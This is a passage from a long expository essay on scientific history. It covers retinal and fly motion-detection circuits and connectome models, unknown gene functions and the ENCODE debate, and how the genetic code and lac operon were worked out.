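That left the question of why the dendrites prefer outward motion. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (2014) described motion detection by the mammalian retina as "unsolved for 50 years" and proposed an answer based on the inputs from bipolar cells. With help from volunteers who traced cells online through the EyeWire project, the researchers found that one type of bipolar cell tends to contact starburst dendrites near the cell body and another type farther out.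 The type that makes contact near the cell body responds later than the other.

Suppose the signal from the near input takes 40 milliseconds longer to reach the tip than the signal from the far input, and an object takes 40 milliseconds to move between the two inputs. During outward motion the object reaches the near input first, and both signals arrive at the tip together. During inward motion they arrive 80 milliseconds apart. The dendrite would then act much like a Hassenstein–Reichardt correlator, and its inhibition of the ganglion cell would act like Barlow and Levick's veto.

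The 2014 work depended more on tracing than on a new microscope. According to *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics*, a 2023 review, researchers obtained these contacts from the images made for the 2011 study. The earlier work had covered starburst cells that respond to light turning off. *Analogous Convergence* then found a similar arrangement of slower and faster inputs in those that respond to light turning on.

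Also in 2016, Ding, Smith and colleagues reconstructed the mouse's starburst circuitry in detail and compared it with the rabbit's in *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*. A mouse's retina is smaller than a rabbit's, so the image of the same moving object covers less distance and moves more slowly across it. *The vertebrate retina* explains that the connections onto starburst cells are in different places in the two species, which tunes each circuit to the speeds its eye receives. A researcher who copied the rabbit's wiring into a model of the mouse would therefore have got some details wrong, even though both animals have the same type of cell.

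### What is still disputed about the starburst dendrite

Biologists still disagree about how much each proposed mechanism contributes to the dendrite's preference for outward motion. The mechanisms differ in whether they rely mainly on excitation or inhibition, and in whether the preference comes from the dendrite itself or from its connections.

Hausselt, Euler and colleagues (2007), in *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells*, argued that the dendrite can produce the preference for outward motion by itself. One possible mechanism depends on the dendrite's shape. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity*, describe how signals that enter near the cell body take time to travel outward, so they add up at the tip with signals that enter later and farther out. This would favour outward motion even if all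 the bipolar cells responded equally fast, whereas the 2014 proposal requires them to respond at different speeds.

Direct tests of those speeds have reached conflicting results. *Classical center-surround receptive fields facilitate novel object detection in retinal bipolar cells* (2022) suggests a possible reason. Earlier researchers had measured the output of bipolar cells with stationary stimuli, but a bipolar cell's timing during motion was only weakly related to its timing when a stationary object appears. *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity* (Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues, 2022) then reported evidence in mice that the timing of the inputs contributes to direction selectivity. *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* (Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues, 2023) found that differences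 between the bipolar cells' receptive fields contribute.

Ganglion cells may not need the starburst cells' dendrites to be direction-selective. In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) disabled one type of GABA receptor in mice and controlled the starburst cells with light, so that their dendrites no longer preferred a direction. The ganglion cells' direction selectivity was "remarkably unaffected". Starburst cells on all sides of a ganglion cell also excite it by releasing acetylcholine, while inhibition comes mostly from those on the null side. The relative timing of excitation and inhibition therefore depends on the direction of motion, which can be enough to make the ganglion cell direction-selective.

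This result is consistent with the 2002 experiment, because Hanson and colleagues found that the two mechanisms normally work together. It also explains why the dispute has been hard to settle. If several mechanisms can each produce much of the effect, disabling one may change little, and showing that one is sufficient does not establish how much the retina relies on it.

Most of this evidence comes from mice and rabbits. Researchers looked for direction-selective ganglion cells in primates for decades before *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reported them. The dendrites of macaque starburst cells also respond more strongly to outward motion. But the corresponding cells in zebrafish larvae are only weakly direction-selective, according to the 2024 commentary *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*.

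### The fly's motion detectors

The fruit fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain behind the eye, contains two types of neuron that detect local motion. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer motion up, down, forward or backward. Researchers published the map of these preferences in 2013, 57 years after Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed their correlator.

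Progress after that was faster than in the retina. Fly geneticists can silence a chosen cell type or make it glow when active. Electron microscopists were meanwhile mapping the inputs to T4 and T5, so researchers could record from identified inputs instead of guessing which cells to study. By 2017, *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* had reported that all the T4 and T5 subtypes combine extra excitation for motion in the preferred direction with suppression for motion in the opposite direction. Voltage recordings from other experiments supported the suppression but not the extra excitation, so the details remained in dispute in the fly too.

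Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, asked whether the wiring and the task together were enough to predict what individual neurons do. They built a network of 45,669 neurons belonging to 64 cell types, with 1,513,231 connections. The activity hᵢ of each neuron follows

τᵢ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ max(0, hⱼ) + rᵢ + lᵢ,

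where τᵢ sets how fast the neuron responds, rᵢ is its resting level and lᵢ is any direct input from light. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and the relative sizes of many of the weights wᵢⱼ. Data on transmitters and receptors supplied the signs.

Neurons of the same type shared their settings, so the network had only 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome. The team trained 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings of neural activity.

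The team then compared the networks with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The median prediction of the ten networks that performed best on the motion task was right for all 32, and the best network alone was right for 30. The ten also correctly predicted that T4 responds more strongly to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. In the best-performing group of networks, T4 detects motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from one side, much as Barlow and Levick had proposed for the rabbit. The networks got some predictions wrong, including the response of a cell type called Tm4.

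Both the wiring and the training mattered. Networks with the fly's wiring but random settings predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but their preferences for direction poorly. Networks given only the connections between cell types, without those between individual cells, made poor predictions even after training.

But the wiring and the task did not determine a single solution. The 50 networks fell into three groups according to how they modelled T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group, downward motion in the second and neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The error of the group with the correct preference was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

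When other researchers retrained the networks for *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026), such small differences in error did not reliably identify the groups that matched the fly's measured responses. A researcher still needs some recordings from the animal to find the right network. Lappalainen and colleagues had shown that a few can help a lot, because the networks they selected for the right T4c preference also gave the right responses in two of T4c's inputs.

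Visual illusions are another test of the model. In "reverse-phi", a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, and flies turn as if it were moving the other way. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that such swaps also disrupted the model's motion signals. But *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found that ordinary image networks trained on the same task can show the illusion too, so the illusion is weak evidence that the model works like a fly.

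The fly model failed a harder test. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern that repeatedly brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 networks would reproduce this response. Only three did so for each of the pattern's two orientations, and none did for both. Silencing T4 and T5 nearly eliminated the tested ability to estimate motion in 40 networks, but the other ten kept more of it. An explanation taken from one trained network may therefore not apply to another, let alone to the fly.

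In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) questioned a different claim, that the fly's wiring helps a network learn faster. An apparent advantage over random wiring disappeared when both networks started from the same random settings. But the comparison covered only five or ten training updates, while the published models had 250,000, so it is only weak evidence of how well the wiring predicts neural activity after training.

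### Where the decades went

Researchers proposed the main algorithm within two years of reporting the rabbit's direction-selective cells, and it has held up fairly well. Finding where and how the retina carries it out took another half-century. Knowing an algorithm does little to identify its circuit, because many circuits can perform the same computation. *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018), a forerunner of the fly network, argues that it may be easier to predict function from structure than structure from function.

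For roughly 27 of the 53 years from 1963 to 2016, researchers lacked a tool that the next major result depended on: two-photon microscopy from 1965 to 1990, and serial block-face electron microscopy from 2002 to 2004. The other 26 years run from 1963 to 1965, from the invention of two-photon microscopy in 1990 to the imaging of starburst dendrites in 2002, and from the invention of the electron-microscopy method in 2004 through the 2011 wiring result to the studies of 2016.

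This division probably understates the time spent waiting for tools, because a new microscope rarely works on every tissue at first, and removing starburst cells also depended on advances in mouse genetics. During the wait, researchers recorded from cells and studied the anatomy that drew attention to starburst cells. Even so, better tools would not have removed the whole delay. The images behind the 2014 proposal already existed in 2011, and biologists were still arguing about the starburst dendrite more than a decade later, even though both kinds of microscope were available.

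## Why does a genome sequence not reveal what the genes do?

In the retina, biologists had a good account of the algorithm decades before they found the cells that carry it out. Genome researchers, by contrast, obtained nearly complete lists of genes for several organisms in the 1990s and are still trying to find out what many of those genes do.

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, a very long sequence made up of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, which it usually then uses to build a protein. Biologists can use the genetic code to translate a gene's bases into the protein's sequence of amino acids. They can often also recognise a resemblance to a protein already studied in another species.

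Researchers published the first complete genome of a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, in 1995. The genomes of baker's yeast, the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the worm *C. elegans* followed in 1996, 1997 and 1998. A draft of the human genome appeared in 2001 and a version without gaps in 2022.

### What "function" adds to a sequence

Biologists use the word "function" for at least three things. One is a protein's biochemical activity, such as cutting RNA. Another is the cellular process it contributes to, such as copying DNA. The third is its effect on the organism, which researchers usually measure by knocking out the gene.

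Biologists can know one of these without knowing the others. Ghatak, King and colleagues (2019), in *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes*, give the example of a gene for an oxidoreductase, an enzyme that moves electrons between molecules. That label does not identify the chemical pathway the enzyme belongs to. Researchers may also find that a cell cannot divide without a certain gene, but not know why. Ghatak and colleagues count a gene as explained only if experiments establish a mechanism that links it to an effect on the cell.

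### How many genes remain unexplained

By that standard, 1,600 of the 4,623 *E. coli* genes in four databases, or 34.6 per cent, still lacked experimental evidence of function 22 years after the sequence appeared. Ghatak and colleagues found no information at all for 111 of them. Another 220 entries were broken genes or stretches of DNA that biologists no longer regard as genes, so the list of genes itself had needed correcting. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* (2026) still cites the figure of about 1,600, though it is probably somewhat out of date.

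How many genes count as unknown depends on the evidence required. Ghatak and colleagues also cite COMBREX, a project that sorted 4,182 protein-coding genes of *E. coli* by the evidence for their function. Experiments had confirmed the function of 57 per cent, 42 per cent had only a predicted function, and 2 per cent had neither. The unknown share is therefore 2 per cent if predictions are accepted and 43 per cent if experiments are required.

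Fission yeast looks better understood, partly because the curators of its database, PomBase, use an easier test, counting a gene as known if they can assign it to any broad process in the cell. An earlier description of the database, *PomBase*, explains that they judge genes by process because cells use the same biochemical activity in many contexts. According to *PomBase in 2026*, 616 of the 5,058 protein-coding genes (12 per cent) were unknown in December 2025, but only 2,732 (54 per cent) had a published role based on experiments in fission yeast itself.

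Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019) applied the same kind of test to humans and two yeasts in *Hidden in plain sight*. They estimated that even in well-studied organisms, about 20 per cent of proteins had no informative description of their role. Many of these proteins are shared by yeasts and humans, which suggests that they do something basic. They also found that the discovery of functions had slowed after a burst in the first decade of genome sequencing.

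### A cell built from genes nobody could explain

Many of the unexplained genes are important. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute showed this in 2016 by building a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with as few genes as they could manage. They started from a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides* with 901 genes, disrupted genes to see which ones the cell could do without, and assembled a smaller genome from chemically made DNA. It had 473 genes, 438 of them for proteins. The cell took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

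The institute's researchers had written and assembled every base of a working genome, but they could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes, nearly a third of the total. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) divides these into 84 with only a general description, such as the type of reaction an enzyme catalyses, and about 65 with no known function.

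Some of the missing functions turned out to be maintenance. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) asked, as an engineer would, what else a working cell must need. Researchers have since assigned several dozen of the genes to jobs such as making harmful by-products safe and removing damaged proteins. Mushegian and colleagues then examined 56 proteins that neither the original study nor Danchin and Fang had explained, and found informative resemblances for 16 but not for the other 40.

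Those 16 results are computer predictions that still need to be tested by experiments. Several only narrow the possibilities, because the protein resembles a known enzyme but lacks the amino acids that make the enzyme work. For example, one essential protein looks like a toxin that modifies other molecules, but it differs from the toxin at all four amino acids needed for that reaction.

There is no single current count of unknown genes to compare with the original 149. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* mentions 30 essential genes of unknown function in JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version of the cell. It also reports that researchers later used computational methods to annotate all 452 of that version's protein-coding genes, which nominally left none unknown. But when Mushegian and colleagues compared their results with earlier predictions, they found only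 three proteins that more than one earlier project had annotated.

### Why experiments give unclear answers

A knockout may have no visible effect because a second gene does the same job, much as one mechanism in the retina can make up for the loss of another. Suppose that genes A and B each make enough of an enzyme for normal growth. If a and b equal 1 when the genes work and 0 when they don't, growth is

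G = max(a, b).

Disabling either gene leaves G at 1, and only disabling both brings it to 0. A researcher who tests one gene at a time would conclude that neither matters. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, the cell's designers had to allow for this, so they stopped removing individually dispensable genes when further removals would have killed the cell or badly slowed its growth. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 4,623 genes form about 10.7 million pairs and 16 billion groups of three.

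A gene may also matter only in certain conditions. *Exploring the Glucose Fluxotype of the E. coli y-ome Using High-Resolution Fluxomics* lists 1,563 poorly understood *E. coli* genes that researchers could delete one at a time without stopping the bacterium from growing on glucose. An earlier survey had detected the proteins of only 218 of these genes in cells grown on glucose. The survey covered only 55 per cent of the bacterium's genes, so some of the other proteins may also have been present. But deleting a gene that a cell is not using is unlikely to reveal the gene's purpose. Ghatak and colleagues likewise found that unexplained genes tended to be less active than explained ones across 78 growth conditions and strains.

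Even when a knockout has a large effect, the obvious interpretation can be wrong. Many bacteria carry a gene for a toxin next to a gene for its antitoxin. Deleting the antitoxin gene can kill the cell because nothing then blocks the toxin. The antitoxin therefore looks essential, although the cell might survive without it if the toxin gene were deleted too.

Mushegian and colleagues describe a toxin-antitoxin gene pair in *M. mycoides*. The minimal cell lacks the toxin gene, so it should no longer need the antitoxin, but disrupting the antitoxin gene still slows its growth. The antitoxin may have a second job, or the disruption may affect neighbouring genes, in which case the experiment would have measured their importance instead.

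### Where researchers choose to look

Part of the delay comes from researchers' preference for genes that are already well studied. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* finds that this preference has changed little in 40 years. It also cites a survey of proteins from many species in which 38.4 per cent had not been linked to any biological process. These included 22.9 per cent of the 100 most abundant proteins in each species, so rarity alone does not explain why proteins are overlooked.

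In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) built the "Unknome", a database that ranks proteins by how little is known about them, to find out what researchers were missing. They chose 260 poorly understood genes that flies share with humans and used RNA interference to reduce their activity in flies. This killed the flies for some genes and affected fertility, movement, development or resistance to stress for others. According to *A machine learning classifier to identify and prioritise genes* (2026), the study showed functions for most of the genes tested.

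That success suggests that the functions of many genes remained unknown because nobody had tried to study them. But finding that a fly dies without a gene doesn't explain what the gene does. Rocha and colleagues studied some of the genes further and confirmed that one belongs to the Notch pathway, through which neighbouring cells signal to each other. Doing the same for all 260 would take much more work than the initial screen.

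### The dispute over "80 per cent functional"

In humans, much of the problem lies outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Genetic studies of disease compare the DNA of many people to find variants (differences in sequence) that are more common in people with a given illness. By June 2017, according to *Current Research on Non-Coding Ribonucleic Acid (RNA)*, only 3.56 per cent of the disease-associated variants in the main catalogue lay in protein-coding regions. The genetic code therefore does not help interpret most of these variants. The low percentage does not show that protein-coding regions are unimportant, since they make up only 1 to 3 per cent of the genome.

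Much of the remaining DNA may regulate genes, for example by binding proteins that switch a gene on in one type of cell. ENCODE, a project to catalogue these regulatory elements, began in 2003. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) analysed 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types and reported "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome".

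The consortium counted a segment as functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a bound protein or a particular way of packaging the DNA. A signature in one type of cell was enough, and researchers did not have to show that the cell would behave differently without it. The lead analyst, Ewan Birney, expected the share of the genome counted as functional to rise as researchers examined more cell types, saying in Discover's *ENCODE* that "80 percent will go to 100 percent".

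Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that natural selection appears to preserve less than 10 per cent of the genome. If a stretch of DNA matters to an organism, some mutations in it should do harm and selection should tend to remove them, so the stretch should differ less between species than DNA where mutations are harmless. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* calls "selected for at the organismal level" a natural definition of function and reports estimates of the functional fraction from 3 to 15 per cent.

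Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, replied that comparisons between species miss much functional DNA. Regulatory DNA can change its sequence more freely than protein-coding DNA and still work, and some of it evolved recently. The ENCODE data give this reply some support, because at least some elements found only in primates show signs of recent selection. The consortium also noted that 65 per cent of non-repetitive primate-specific DNA fell within its elements, but this overlap is weak evidence of function because the elements cover 80 per cent of the whole genome.

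Other definitions of "functional" give different totals. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of evidence, including conservation and biochemical signals, to estimate the probability that each base is functional. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* used the genomes of 240 mammals to look for bases that selection has preserved.

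| What counts as functional | Share of the human genome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal in ENCODE's catalogue | 80.4% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| The same, without RNA and broad packaging marks | 44.2% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| A probability above one half, from 22 kinds of evidence | 33.3% | *A Statistical Framework* |
| Some degree of preservation across mammals | about 13% | *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint* |
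| ENCODE's strictest count of protein-binding sites | 8.5% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| The strongest signs of preservation across mammals | 3.5% | *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint* |

The 80 per cent figure is a reasonable measure of how much of the genome is biochemically active somewhere in the body, but poor evidence of how much the body needs. Members of the project later moved towards a narrower claim. *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014) recommends combining biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence. By 2020 ENCODE's definition, given in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, required biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles" in regulation. *Perspectives on ENCODE* describes nearly a million human elements as candidates that "may serve functional roles".

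Finding a regulatory element also doesn't show which gene it regulates. In the 2012 data, the consortium could link only 39 per cent of its likely enhancers (elements that increase a gene's activity) to a proposed target gene. In an experiment covering 1 per cent of the genome, each gene's starting point touched on average 3.9 distant elements, and each of those elements touched on average 2.5 starting points. Between 50 and 60 per cent of these contacts appeared in only one of the four cell types tested. To explain how a variant contributes to a disease, researchers may therefore also have to identify the gene and cell type involved.

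### Simulating a whole cell

Systems biologists try to explain a cell's behaviour by modelling its parts together. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first model to cover nearly all the known molecular activity of a cell. They chose the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* because it has only 525 genes, and relatively few have unknown functions. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the model still needed 1,900 parameters from more than 900 publications.

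Karr and colleagues divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modeled each with the mathematics that suited it. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* explains that the program calculated each process separately, one second of the cell's life at a time. The processes share molecules and energy, so the results of one second set the conditions for the next. Simulating one division took about ten hours on a cluster of 128 processors, roughly as long as the real cell takes to divide.

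*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells matched experiments on the bacterium's division rate, composition and gene activity. The model also predicted the flow of carbon through the cell's central chemical reactions and the distribution of RNA and protein levels. Growth and composition are weaker tests than the others because measurements of them also helped to set the model's parameters.

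A group led by Zaida Luthey-Schulten published a model of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A in 2022. The model used the cell's geometry from electron microscope images and simulated its reactions over time. *Investigation of Genome Biology* reports that annotation or experiment supported 98 per cent of the enzymatic reactions and that the simulations generally agreed with laboratory results. The simulations also showed how the cell divides its energy among tasks and how shortages slow the production of RNA and protein. In 2025 the group extended the simulation to a complete cell cycle in three dimensions, including growth, chromosome copying and division.

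The 2022 model reproduced much of the cell's normal behaviour even though 30 essential genes had no known function. Because the simulation assigns those genes no function, it cannot explain why the real cell dies without them. Whole-cell models have therefore reached the third stopping point, prediction, for many measurements of undisturbed cells, but only partly for interventions.

### AlphaFold and AlphaGenome

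More recent systems make predictions without modelling the cell's processes one by one. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from experimentally determined shapes and from the sequences of related proteins. Its predictions are often accurate enough to guide laboratory work, but its weights do not give people a set of rules for working out how a new protein folds.

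Knowing a protein's correct shape may not reveal its function either. AlphaFold had predicted structures for all the proteins of *M. mycoides*, including the unexplained ones that Mushegian and colleagues studied. Comparing those structures with known ones helped when sequences alone were inconclusive, but more than half of the new functional predictions needed only sequence comparisons. One protein had the overall shape of a thioredoxin, a common enzyme, but lacked the two amino acids that a thioredoxin uses to catalyze reactions. AlphaFold confidently predicted that one half of another protein, MMSYN1_0835, is shaped like a cupped palm, but no known protein matched it, and its function is still unknown.

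AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses the DNA outside protein-coding regions. It takes a sequence of up to a million bases and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how much RNA a type of cell makes from each part and where proteins bind. Its training data included results from ENCODE. To estimate the effect of a variant, a researcher runs the network on the sequence with and without it and compares the outputs:

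effect = f(sequence with the variant) − f(original sequence).

The result is a predicted change in molecular activity in a given type of cell. Whether that change contributes to a disease is a separate question, as it was for ENCODE's elements. The network also does not explain why the variant has its effect. A researcher can look for the reason by changing each base in the region to each of the three alternatives and seeing which changes alter the prediction most, which takes 3,000 predictions for a stretch of 1,000 bases. This is much faster than altering living cells, but it shows only what the network responds to, so biologists still have to check that the cell responds in the same way.

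## Why were the genetic code and the lac operon worked out so quickly?

About a third of *E. coli*'s genes still lack an experimentally established function. Yet in the 1960s biologists used the same bacterium to explain two basic cell mechanisms within a few years. One was the genetic code, the table that relates the bases in a gene to the amino acids in a protein. The other was the lac operon, a switch that turns on the genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk.

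### Codes invented on paper

James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix in 1953, and its structure suggested that the order of DNA's bases carries the genetic information. DNA has four kinds of base, and cells build proteins from 20 common amino acids. If each word of the code has n bases, there are 4ⁿ possible words: 4 of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three. Three is therefore the shortest length that can specify 20 amino acids, with 44 words left over.

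The physicist George Gamow soon proposed a code that would explain why there are 20 amino acids. In *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Roth describes how Gamow imagined each amino acid fitting into a diamond-shaped gap between four bases. The left and right bases formed one of DNA's two kinds of pair, and the top and bottom bases could be any two. If swapping left with right or top with bottom made no difference, there were 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of gap. But neighbouring gaps shared bases, so changing one base would change two or three amino acids, whereas the insulin of sheep and rats differs by only one amino acid.

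Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, derived the same number from a different idea. They asked how a cell could locate the start of each three-base word, and suggested a code in which only one way of dividing a sequence into threes gives meaningful words. Such a code cannot include AAA, because AAAAAA would contain that word at several positions. The same reasoning excludes the other three triplets of identical bases. The remaining 60 triplets form 20 groups, such as AGU, GUA and UAG, whose members have the same bases in the same circular order. Each group can supply only one word, since AGUAGU also contains GUA and UAG. The maximum is therefore (64 − 4)/3 = 20 words.

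They also showed that a code can reach this maximum. In one such code, the bases are numbered 1 to 4, and the words are the triplets whose middle number is larger than the first and at least as large as the third. This gives 2 words with 2 in the middle, 6 with 3 and 12 with 4, for a total of 20. A triplet read one place too late starts with the last two bases of a word, so its middle number is not larger than its first and it cannot be a word. A triplet read two places too late ends with the first two bases of the next word, so its third number is larger than its middle one and it cannot be a word either.

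The comma-free code was elegant and predicted the correct number of amino acids, 20, but it was wrong. Its inventors presented it cautiously in *Codes Without Commas* (1957) and asked for direct experimental support. According to Roth, it still dominated thinking about the genetic code for the next few years.

### Adding and removing bases

In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961) used T4, a virus that infects *E. coli*, to test how cells read the code. T4 needs a certain gene to grow on one strain of the bacterium but not on another. The team could therefore use the second strain to breed viruses in which that gene was broken, and test whether the gene worked by checking if the viruses grew on the first.

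They started with a mutant made by a chemical that they believed adds or removes bases. Suppose a cell reads three bases at a time from a fixed starting point. The sentence below, made of three-letter words, shows the effect of adding (X) or removing letters.

| Change | How the sentence reads in threes |
|---|---|
| None | THE OLD MAN SAW THE DOG |
| One letter added | THE OXL DMA NSA WTH EDO G |
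| One added, one removed | THE OXL DMN SAW THE DOG |
| Two added | THE OXL DXM ANS AWT HED OG |
| Three added | THE OXL DXM AXN SAW THE DOG |

If every word has n letters, the rest of the sentence is readable again when the net number of letters added or removed is a multiple of n. A virus can survive the garbled stretch if that part of the protein is not essential, and the team had chosen such a region.

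Nobody could yet read a DNA sequence, so the team labelled the original mutation "+" and mutations that compensated for it "−". They tested 14 combinations of two mutations of the same sign, and none of the viruses grew. For 28 combinations of a + with a −, they predicted that 19 would grow and that the other nine would fail because the garbled stretch contained an unacceptable triplet. All 28 predictions were right. Finally, they made six viruses with three mutations of the same sign, and all six grew. They concluded that a word has three bases or, less probably, a multiple of three.

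Biologists later found that one of those six viruses was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points to DNA sequencing from 1987 that showed one of its "−" mutations was an insertion of two bases. The other two were deletions of one base each, so the net change was 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which would restore the reading for words of any length. The conclusion still holds because the same insertion also restored growth when combined with an insertion of one base, for a total of three added bases. *Rich Losick's Farewell Publication Reexamines a Molecular Biology Milestone*, from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, reports that two of Losick's colleagues thought the 1961 paper had anticipated the problem. The 1961 paper's formal notation did allow for changes of more than one base.

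The experiment also gave a reason to doubt the comma-free code. In that code, every triplet in the misread stretch between a + and a − mutation would be meaningless, yet viruses could grow with the two mutations some distance apart. Crick and colleagues concluded that most amino acids probably have more than one triplet.

### The first word, and the rest of the table

The genetic experiments could show how long a word was but not which amino acid it stood for. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, first matched a word to its amino acid in May 1961. They ground up *E. coli* to make an extract that could produce protein in a test tube. They then destroyed the DNA, so that the cell's own RNA messages ran out, and added artificial RNA whose only base was uracil (U), the RNA counterpart of DNA's thymine.

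Nirenberg and Matthaei made the amino acids radioactive and measured how much radioactivity ended up in protein, to find out which amino acid this RNA specified. *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) reported that with radioactive phenylalanine, adding the RNA raised the count from 44 to 39,800 per minute per milligram of protein. Other artificial RNAs had almost no effect on the phenylalanine count. The experiment did not show how long a word was, but combined with the triplet result it meant that UUU, which the comma-free code had ruled out as a word, stands for phenylalanine.

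Crick and colleagues wrote that December that the code "may well be solved within a year", but it took about five. The second part of Roth's article on ChemistryViews attributes the delay to the difficulty of making RNA with a chosen sequence. The available enzyme joined different bases in random order, so Nirenberg's group and a rival group under Severo Ochoa at first had to work with random sequences.

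In RNA that is 75 per cent U and 25 per cent G (guanine), for example, UUU should make up (3/4)³ = 42 per cent of triplets. UUG, UGU and GUU should each make up (3/4)² × 1/4 = 14 per cent, a third as much. An amino acid that enters the protein about a third as often as phenylalanine therefore probably has a word with two Us and a G. Leucine, cysteine and valine all entered at about that rate, and the method could not show which word belonged to which amino acid. Nirenberg (1968) reports in his Nobel lecture, *The genetic code*, that the groups assigned the composition of about 50 words this way, and that later work confirmed 43.

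In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to determine the order of the bases in each three-letter word. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, bind RNA together with the carrier molecule that brings the matching amino acid. Nirenberg and Leder found that three bases of RNA were enough for this binding. They could therefore add one triplet of known sequence, collect the ribosomes on a filter and measure which radioactive amino acid had stuck to them. This showed that GUU codes for valine, UGU for cysteine and UUG for leucine.

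The chemist Gobind Khorana instead made long RNAs with repeating sequences. Repeats of AC (adenine and cytosine) contain only the words ACA and CAC, and they produced a protein in which threonine and histidine alternated. Repeats of AAC can be read as all AAC, all ACA or all CAA, and they produced chains of threonine, asparagine or glutamine. ACA is the only word common to both experiments and threonine is the only amino acid common to both, so ACA means threonine and CAC means histidine. By 1966 the groups had worked out the meaning of all 64 words, including three that end a protein.

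### A switch for digesting lactose

Nirenberg had originally wanted to study how cells control their genes. In his personal account, *Deciphering the genetic code* (2004), he recalls that in 1959 he thought the most exciting work in molecular biology was the experiments of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris. They were studying why *E. coli* makes large amounts of β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits lactose, only when lactose is present.

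They had mutants that made the enzyme all the time. These mutants had a defect in a gene called i, which is separate from z, the gene for the enzyme. The broken i gene might have produced a substance that switched z on, or the working i gene might have produced a repressor, which switched z off.

Jacob, Monod and Arthur Pardee distinguished between these explanations by mating bacteria. When bacteria mate, a donor passes DNA to a recipient but little else. The donors had working copies of both genes, the recipients had broken copies of both, and there was no lactose. If the broken i gene switched z on, the recipients should have kept making the enzyme after receiving a working z. They began making it within minutes but stopped after an hour or more. The repressor explained this well, because the recipients had none at first and needed time to make it from the donor's i gene. When the researchers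 reversed the roles, the recipients already contained repressor and made no enzyme.

Further mutants revealed the operator, the place on the DNA where the repressor acts. Jacob and Monod used bacteria with two copies of the region, written here on either side of a slash. A plus marks a working part, a minus marks a broken one, and oᶜ marks an operator that does not respond to the repressor.

| Genes in the cell | Enzyme without lactose | Enzyme with lactose |
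|---|---|---|
| i⁺ o⁺ z⁺ | no | yes |
| i⁻ o⁺ z⁺ | yes | yes |
| i⁻ o⁺ z⁺ / i⁺ o⁺ z⁻ | no | yes |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁺ / i⁺ o⁺ z⁻ | yes | yes |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁻ / i⁺ o⁺ z⁺ | no | yes |

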